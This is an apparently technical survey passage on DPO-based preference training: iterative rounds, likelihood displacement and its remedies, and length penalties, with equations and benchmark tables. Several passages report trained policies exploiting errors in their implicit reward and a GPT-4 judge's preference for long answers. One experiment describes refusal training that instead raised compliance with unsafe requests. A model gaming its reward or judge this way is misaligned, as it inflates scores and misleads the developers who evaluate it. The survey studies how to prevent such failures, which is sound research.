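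Restarting each round from the original model may also limit the damage. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracked traits labelled "lucky" and "bliss" in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over repeated cycles of DPO. The traits usually grew stronger when each cycle continued from the previous model, and some runs ended at an extreme, but the traits mostly did not grow stronger when each cycle restarted from the original model. Sentences became much shorter in these DPO experiments, whereas answers became longer in the chat experiments above. Repetition therefore amplifies whatever tendency the pairs contain, whether or not that tendency is toward longer answers.

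Other proposals change the judge or its scores. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak model to label data for a stronger one. It warns that this may work poorly in online DPO unless developers keep updating the judge as the policy changes. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's preference margins based on how similar the two answers are in meaning, because a raw win rate may exaggerate the difference between near-duplicates.

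### Loss of variety and shrinking gains

Self-rewarding can narrow the range of a model's answers even without an outside judge to exploit. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the self-reward as the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

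When the model's own log-probabilities serve as the reward, each round makes its more likely answers even more likely, whether or not they are good. At $\beta = 1$, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% after one round, and to 96% and 4% after three. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but otherwise it reinforces the model's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues used written scores instead of log-probabilities, so their models don't necessarily concentrate on a few answers this quickly.

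*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found a related effect in practice. Over successive rounds, the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers became more alike, which shrinks DPO's gradient. The paper proposes taking the rejected answers from the initial model to keep the contrast large. T-SPIN uses the original model's answers for a similar purpose. However, these answers become outdated as the policy improves, which is the problem fresh sampling was meant to solve.

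Gains usually shrink from round to round, even when training remains stable. SPPO on Mistral added 7.7, 2.1 and 1.6 points in its three rounds. On Llama 3, it added 8.8 points in the first round and about 3.5 in each of the next two, so some models may benefit from more than three rounds.

Chat scores can also rise while other abilities decline. When Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral, its GSM8K score fell from 41.9 to 32.3, mostly in the last round. With SPPO, the score was 42.7 after three rounds, slightly above where it began. Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval 2. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual steps of a solution, because a single score for a long calculation doesn't identify which step was wrong.

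## Stopping the preferred answer from losing probability

DPO often lowers a model's scores in mathematics and reasoning, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. One suspected cause is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable even as the DPO loss falls.

Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability starts at −10 and the rejected answer's at −12, and training moves them to −14 and −20. The log-ratios are then −4 and −8. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is

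$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1 \times (-4 - (-8))\big) = -\log\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.51,$$

down from 0.69 at the start. But the model is now about 55 times less likely ($e^4$) to write the preferred answer.

### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed the DPO-Positive (DPOP) loss to prevent this in *Smaug*, which is also the name of the family of models they trained. DPOP limits the fall in the preferred answer's probability but does not control answer length. This account and all the results below come from independent papers that restate or test DPOP.

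Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right)\right)\right].$$

The last term is zero when the preferred answer is at least as probable as under the reference model, so DPOP is then identical to DPO. In the example, the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 4. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 20, which changes the gap from 4 to −16 and raises the loss to 1.78.

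Once the penalty is active, a change in the preferred answer's log-probability counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as an equal change in the rejected answer's. The preferred answer can still lose probability while the loss falls, but at $\lambda = 5$ this happens only if the rejected answer's log-probability falls more than six times as far. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's by 10, the loss is 0.51, the same as DPO's in the first example.

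Published versions of the formula differ in where they put the penalty. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) also puts it inside the sigmoid, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts it outside, as a separate term added to the DPO loss. The penalty's gradient with respect to the preferred answer's log-probability is at most $\beta\lambda$ (0.5 at the usual settings) when the penalty is inside the sigmoid, and always $\lambda$ (5) when it is outside. A developer who copies $\lambda = 5$ into the second formula therefore gets a penalty at least ten times as strong.

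The acronym can also cause confusion. Sun uses "DPOP" for an unrelated loss, which penalises an answer that the reference model generated.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues say that likelihood displacement is especially severe when the two answers are almost identical, such as "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". Pal and colleagues built training sets with many such pairs from the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag and from MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems.

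In a pair like this, the tokens before the first difference have the same context in both answers, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel exactly. At the first difference, training raises the probability of "4" and lowers that of "5", as intended. The problem comes from the later tokens, which are the same in both answers but follow different contexts.

Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the correct sum and 0.6 after the wrong one. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Lowering a token's score by a small amount $\delta$ lowers its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is its probability. The log-probability therefore falls by about $0.1\delta$ in the preferred answer and $0.4\delta$ in the rejected one, which widens the gap between the two answers and reduces DPO's loss.

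The two contexts differ by a single digit and have similar internal representations, so an update tends to move the word's score in the same direction in both, instead of raising it in one and lowering it in the other. The word then becomes less likely in both answers. This can happen at every token of a long shared ending, until the preferred answer has lost more probability than it gained from "4".

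DPOP can reverse the update. When active at $\lambda = 5$, the penalty multiplies the preferred answer's $0.1\delta$ by six, to $0.6\delta$. This is larger than the rejected answer's $0.4\delta$, so training raises the word's score instead of lowering it.

### Adding a likelihood term

A more common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

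$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right],$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. Papers often call this term the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Unlike DPOP's penalty, it pushes the preferred answer's probability up throughout training, even when that probability is already above its starting value.

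Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B Chat to solve problems step by step. The model wrote 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K. The researchers then made up to ten pairs per problem, each with one solution that reached the correct final answer and one that did not, so they needed no reward model. They used similar procedures for ARC-Challenge and for MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

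| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Further rounds raised the scores in the last row to 81.6%, 86.7% and 20.8%. Running SFT and then DPO did not produce the same benefit on GSM8K or MATH, so the likelihood term has to be included during preference training.

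The log-probabilities on GSM8K are consistent with displacement being the cause. DPO lowered the probability of the correct solutions, especially when training started from the SFT model. SFT alone raised it, but raised the probability of the wrong solutions almost as much. Only the combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The results on ARC-Challenge and MATH fit this explanation less well. DPO left the log-probability of the preferred answers roughly unchanged or slightly higher on both tasks, yet on MATH it still did no better than the starting model. The likelihood term must therefore do more than keep that probability from falling. It may also act as ordinary imitation of correct solutions, which by itself raised the MATH score by 4.3 points.

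Pang and colleagues also doubt that the term is always necessary. Their model wrote both answers in almost every pair, so both had a reasonably high probability from the start, and they say it is unclear whether the same holds for answers from other models. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used their loss to reduce a model's tendency to side with the user in social conflicts. It built the pairs from a model's own samples and reports that the loss worked better than plain DPO.

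### How strong the added term should be

Cho and colleagues argue that the likelihood term tends to dominate training. DPO's push on the preferred answer is at most $\beta$ and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, while the likelihood term's push stays constant. With their formula at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term's push is at least ten times as strong as DPO's from the start of training. The model could then overfit the preferred answers and move far from the reference model.

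However, their formula, unlike Pang and colleagues', does not divide by the answer's length. For a 300-token answer, Pang and colleagues' likelihood term pushes with a strength of only 1/300, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. It becomes stronger than DPO's push only after the gap between the log-ratios exceeds about 34. The same value of $\alpha$ can therefore make the likelihood term dominant in one implementation and weak in another.

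The gentle version doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer keeps its probability. In the first example, the DPO loss fell by 0.18 while the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 4. At $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term rises by 4 divided by the answer's length. For any answer longer than 22 tokens, that increase is less than 0.18, so the combined loss still falls.

### Tests of both remedies

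To see how the losses behave under heavy training, Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both answers lost probability. Under DPOP and under DPO with the likelihood term, the preferred answer gained probability and the rejected one lost it. The likelihood term pushed the preferred answer's probability towards 100%, and the model's KL divergence from the reference reached 347, compared with 372 for DPO and 240 for DPOP.

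They also trained a tiny network to choose among four possible answers to each of four prompts, with some answers missing from the preference data. DPOP kept the preferred answers from losing probability but hardly made them more likely. It reduced the loss mainly by pushing the probability of the rejected answers towards zero, and in some cases that probability went to answers outside the data.

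Their alternative, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how much the loss can gain from suppressing the rejected answer. Inside the DPO loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = m\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

(The original paper writes $\lambda$ for $m$.) At $m = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference model's probability. Reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero then adds at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the gap, and any further increase must come from the preferred answer. In the first example, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.87. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability.

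To test instruction following, Cho and colleagues trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset and averaged the four accuracy measures of the IFEval benchmark. To test mathematics, they trained on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, and evaluated on the GSM8K benchmark.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
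| DPO with the likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

DPOP beat DPO by 1.2 and 1.6 points on the small model and was 0.3 points behind on the larger one. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of about two points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. Adding the likelihood term gave worse results than DPO alone on GSM8K here, whereas it added 11 points in Pang and colleagues' experiment. The models, data and possibly the strength of the term differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but developers can't expect the large gain on Llama 2 everywhere. Cho and colleagues, who reported BDPO's lead, also designed the method.

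### Similar internal representations

Likelihood displacement may not be best explained by how few tokens differ between the two answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced it with one-token answers, which have no shared ending that could lose probability. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

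The preferred answer can lose probability because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and stores another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Each token's score then rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

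A made-up example with two dimensions shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first number measures negative meaning and the second measures how suitable the word is as a short reply. If "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1), then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden vector changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" and "Never" are both negative, but "No" is less negative and a better short reply, so the change favors words with those two qualities. "Yes" gains the most because it is as good a short reply as "No" and less negative.

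For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. They tested this by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback and training three models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the scores matched the order of the displacement on every model. Pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely.

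Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement in the same test. This is evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, but it doesn't refute the argument about near-identical pairs, which are probably rare in a chat dataset. Two identical answers have a CHES score of zero. A pair can score higher if the rejected answer is much longer, because the hidden vectors usually point in similar directions and a longer answer adds more of them. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers.

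### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a case where displacement could do harm. They trained Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to break ties.

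After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result, because refusal was the training data's only purpose.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of the dispreferred refusal and, because the two are so similar, can also lower the probability of the preferred one. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the requests. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates also fell.

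Adding a likelihood term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when larger shares were kept. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both answers refuse or neither does.

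The experiment also shows a risk of sampling pairs from the model itself. Fresh samples keep the data relevant to the current model, but the two answers may not differ in the way the developer cares about. A model that already behaves well on most prompts writes two similar answers to many of them, and repeated rounds of DPO make this more common.

### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

Razin and colleagues infer that likelihood displacement is often benign, since DPO has improved many chat models despite it. A question such as how to plan a holiday has many good answers, so if one recorded answer becomes 55 times less likely, the model may write a different good one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that only a few answers are correct in mathematics, so the lost probability is more likely to go to wrong ones.

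In some cases, the preferred answer should lose probability. Suppose the reference model writes three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. If the dataset compares only the first two, the second is the preferred answer, yet its probability should fall from 33% to 11%. DPOP and the likelihood term discourage this drop. They make most sense when the preferred answers are good in themselves, as correct solutions are, and less sense when they are only the better of two poor samples.

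DPO can't use the third answer either, because the data contain no comparison with it. The usual RLHF penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average of $t \log t$ over the reference model's answers, where $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a modified RLHF problem whose penalty counts only the answers in the dataset. The loss therefore has little control over answers outside the dataset.

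The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. When the penalty includes every answer, it is still lowest when the policy matches the reference model, since one answer can lose probability only if others gain it. When the penalty includes only the recorded answers, it is lowest when each of them has fallen to 37% of its original probability. In any optimal solution to the modified problem, the recorded answers fall at least that far, as long as some unrecorded answer has an equal or higher reward. This condition nearly always holds, because the dataset usually contains only two of the enormous number of possible answers to each prompt.

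Pipano and colleagues therefore replace $t \log t$ with $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO's loss with each answer's $\beta$ divided by its $t$, so $\beta$ grows as an answer loses probability. This doesn't rule out the fall in the first example, which would bring the SquaredPO loss almost to zero, but smaller changes are enough to lower the loss. If the preferred answer's probability doesn't change, a fall of about 1.2 in the rejected answer's log-probability reduces the SquaredPO loss as much as a fall of 4 reduces DPO's. In tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than under DPO but describe the benchmark results only as competitive, which suggests that reducing displacement alone did not make the model much better.

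The total log-probability also doesn't show which tokens became less likely. A drop of 4 spread evenly over 200 tokens makes each token about 2% less likely, which would hardly change what the model writes. If the whole drop falls on one token, that token becomes about 98% less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that a significant part of the displacement came from such outlier tokens. It added a regularisation term that uses these low-probability tokens to reshape the reward, and this kept the preferred answers' likelihood roughly constant under DPO.

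Displacement may not appear until late in a run. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit reward of preferred answers while training models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after step 1,000. Limiting the pressure on the preferred answer, so that most of the change fell on the rejected one, kept the reward fairly steady without narrowing the gap between the two answers. A developer who checks only the first few hundred steps could miss the decline, which the DPO loss would not show. Sampling new answers during training and checking whether they are correct, or still refuse unsafe requests, tests more directly whether the lost probability has gone to worse answers.

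## Penalising length in the DPO loss

DPO also makes a model's answers much longer than its training data would suggest. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this effect on two datasets where preferred answers are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones: 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in AnthropicHH, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in Reddit TL;DR. These differences are small compared with the variation within each dataset, which in AnthropicHH has a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. Yet after DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

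Some corrections add an explicit penalty on length to the DPO loss. Others reduce the influence of the longer answer's extra tokens.

### Where the extra length comes from

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio. They used linear regression to test how well an answer's length predicts its reward. Length had little or no relation to the reward for answers in the datasets, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance for answers the trained policy generated. They conclude that DPO exploits errors in its implicit reward outside the training data, much as RLHF exploits errors in a reward model.

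However, some of this correlation would appear in any policy that has moved away from its reference model. When the policy writes an answer, each token adds a non-negative amount to the log-ratio on average, because that average is a KL divergence. If the average is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of about 5 and a 200-token answer about 10, even if the policy has no preference for length. The models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty also had this correlation, although their answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. The correlation alone therefore can't explain why DPO's answers get longer.

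In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeated the regression on Pythia models of three sizes. Length explained more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

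The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it also favours length during training. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.1, the total rises by 30 for a 300-token preferred answer and by 20 for a 200-token rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, that difference gives a reward gap of 1.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how the length of preferred answers affects DPO. They used DPO to train Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, separately on two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. The preferred answer was always the longer one in the first subset and the shorter one in the second. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the first subset but only 40.6 after training on the second, which also reduced its IFEval accuracy from 37.2 to 6.0.

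Lu and colleagues' own loss, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens from both answers. A model trained with it on the pairs with shorter preferred answers scored 49.7, so most of the damage came from DPO's loss rather than the data. They attribute the damage to DPO underestimating the reward of short preferred answers. Likelihood displacement is another possible cause, since Razin and colleagues found that the pairs most prone to it often had longer rejected answers.

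### Deriving R-DPO

The loss that Park and colleagues propose, usually called R-DPO, charges the policy a fixed amount $\alpha$ for every token it writes. The RLHF objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The reward $r$ is still the one behind people's choices, including any liking they have for long answers. With $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$, the steps that led to DPO give the optimal policy

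$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x).$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. The length term remains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big].$$

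The new term penalises length even though it lowers the loss when the preferred answer is longer. It attributes part of the preference to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that pair.

At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the length term alone determines a pair's weight in the gradient. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and answers of 300 and 200 tokens, the term is 1 if the longer answer is preferred, and the weight is $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If the shorter answer is preferred, the term is −1 and the weight is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Plain DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.50. R-DPO therefore uses both kinds of pairs but gives much more weight to those in which the shorter answer is preferred.

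The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$ as well as $\alpha$. In the optimal policy, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 0.90, and 100 extra tokens make an answer about 22,000 times less likely than it would be without the penalty. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect on this factor as doubling $\alpha$.

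### R-DPO's results

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on AnthropicHH and TL;DR with several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They sampled 256 answers from each model, and GPT-4 compared them with the preferred answers in the data. At a given $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter, while the win rate rose slightly on AnthropicHH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 90% margin of error of about 5 points. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a similar win rate with shorter answers suggests some improvement.

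R-DPO's gains over plain DPO are larger when the two models' answers are equally long. With a low $\beta$, R-DPO wrote answers about as long as plain DPO's with $\beta = 0.5$, but its win rate was nearly 20% higher on AnthropicHH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR. The high $\beta$ kept plain DPO's answers short by keeping the policy close to the reference model, which also limited what it could learn. A length penalty therefore seems a better way to shorten answers than a high $\beta$. The comparison doesn't show that R-DPO writes better answers than DPO when both use the same $\beta$.

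Experiments with the penalty may also explain why DPO often stops improving after a few hundred steps. On AnthropicHH with $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence continued to rise. With the penalty, length barely rose early on and the win rate improved steadily over two epochs. The final R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the final DPO model, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

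The paper describes its settings inconsistently, which makes these results hard to reproduce. For TL;DR, it gives $\alpha = 0.05$ in one experiment and values of 0.2 and 0.5 in another, while the appendix lists 0.02 and 0.05. If the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer, its initial weight is 0.38 at $\alpha = 0.05$ but only 0.007 at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the higher setting would almost discard the pair. The text also gives $\beta$ as 0.01 in one place, while the listed settings include 0.1. It names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

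The length penalty had little effect in a small test on another model, Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback with $\alpha = 0.05$. The average answer length on MT-Bench fell from 276 to 269 tokens, and the score rose from 6.48 to 6.50.

### Over-optimisation and repeated rounds

If length exploitation were the main reason DPO peaks early, a length penalty should prevent the later decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. The win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, with or without the penalty. R-DPO had higher length-corrected win rates than plain DPO, but it did worse in runs that stayed near the reference. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO over-optimises, and the steady improvement on AnthropicHH may not carry over to other tasks.

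A penalty matters more when developers repeat DPO on new answers, because each round can make the answers longer. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds on OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used a separate reward model to judge the answers. Without a penalty, answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew to an average of 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The raw win rate was 57.6%, but the length-controlled rate was 45.5%. With R-DPO's penalty from the second round onwards ($\alpha = 0.02$), answers stayed near 2,000 characters and the length-controlled win rate was 50.5%.

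On Arena-Hard, the penalised model won 20.7% of comparisons, compared with 18.1% for the unpenalised one. A single round of plain DPO scored higher than both, at 22.1%. The penalised model's GSM8K score also fell from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. Wu and colleagues saw a similar fall with ordinary iterative DPO, so the cause may be the repeated training rather than the penalty. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also tried R-DPO in repeated rounds but reported only a limited reduction in length.

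### SamPO and LD-DPO

R-DPO keeps the implicit reward as a sum over all tokens and adds a term to offset length, whereas SamPO sums over the same number of tokens in both answers. If the shorter answer in a pair has $T$ tokens, SamPO picks $T$ tokens at random from the longer answer and adds up only their log-ratios. In the example where every token's log-ratio is 0.1, a 300-token answer and a 200-token answer both get a total of 20, so the reward gap is zero instead of 1.

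On Tulu 2, Lu and colleagues found that SamPO reduced DPO's average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 from 372 to 339 tokens and raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 17.6%. R-DPO shortened answers to 250 tokens but reached a win rate of only 13.4%. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, human annotators rated 78.2% of answers acceptable with SamPO and 72.0% with DPO, averaged over three kinds of task.

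LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps all the tokens but discounts those beyond the length of the shorter answer. If that length is $T$, it replaces the longer answer's log-probability with

$$\sum_{i \le T} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \kappa \sum_{i > T} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. (The original paper writes $\alpha$ for $\kappa$.) At $\kappa = 1$, this is plain DPO, and at $\kappa = 0$ the extra tokens don't count at all. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the 300-token answer in the example gets a total of 25.

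Liu, Bai and colleagues justify LD-DPO with the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one, and they infer that DPO favours long preferred answers. But training adjusts the model's weights, and a change in the weights alters an answer's probability in proportion to that probability, which exactly cancels the difference. DPO's gradient therefore gives both log-probabilities equal weight, so the sum over tokens is a better argument for LD-DPO.

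They tested the method on six starting models, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length (in tokens) in brackets. "Base" means they fine-tuned the base model themselves before preference training.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.7% (266) | 7.6% (198) | 8.8% (259) | 10.4% (208) |
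| Llama 3 8B, base | 12.6% (235) | 12.2% (155) | 14.6% (200) | 16.8% (144) |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 10.2% (204) | 8.8% (168) | 10.9% (187) | 12.1% (155) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 25.5% (487) | 26.3% (461) | 26.1% (484) | 28.2% (449) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% (393) | 41.1% (318) | 40.8% (368) | 44.0% (308) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 35.6% (437) | 38.9% (365) | 37.1% (399) | 40.9% (356) |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate in every row and the shortest answers in all but one. However, Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of $\kappa$ for LD-DPO, their own method, and list only one value of $\alpha$ for R-DPO. SamPO's lead over R-DPO also depends on who ran the test. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO was 4.6 points ahead in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, who designed it, but 0.3 points behind in those by Liu, Bai and colleagues.

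### Learning the length coefficient

R-DPO needs a value for $\alpha$, and a poor choice can make answers far too short. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the coefficient during training instead. Their method handles any measurable feature of an answer that annotators might favour, such as length or formatting. For length, the simplest version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + b\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\Big)\Big],$$

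where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. (The original paper writes $\theta$ for $b$.) The term takes the place of R-DPO's $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, but training adjusts $b$ along with the policy.

Preference data alone can't determine $b$. Suppose $b = 0.8$ and the policy's implicit reward ignores length. Setting $b$ to zero and adding 0.8 to the implicit reward of every long answer would give exactly the same predicted preferences. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, preference data can't distinguish a bias towards length shared by annotators from longer answers being better. They start training with the policy at the reference model and $b$ at zero, and in their experiments $b$ absorbed most of the length preference. They describe how much of it to remove as a normative choice.

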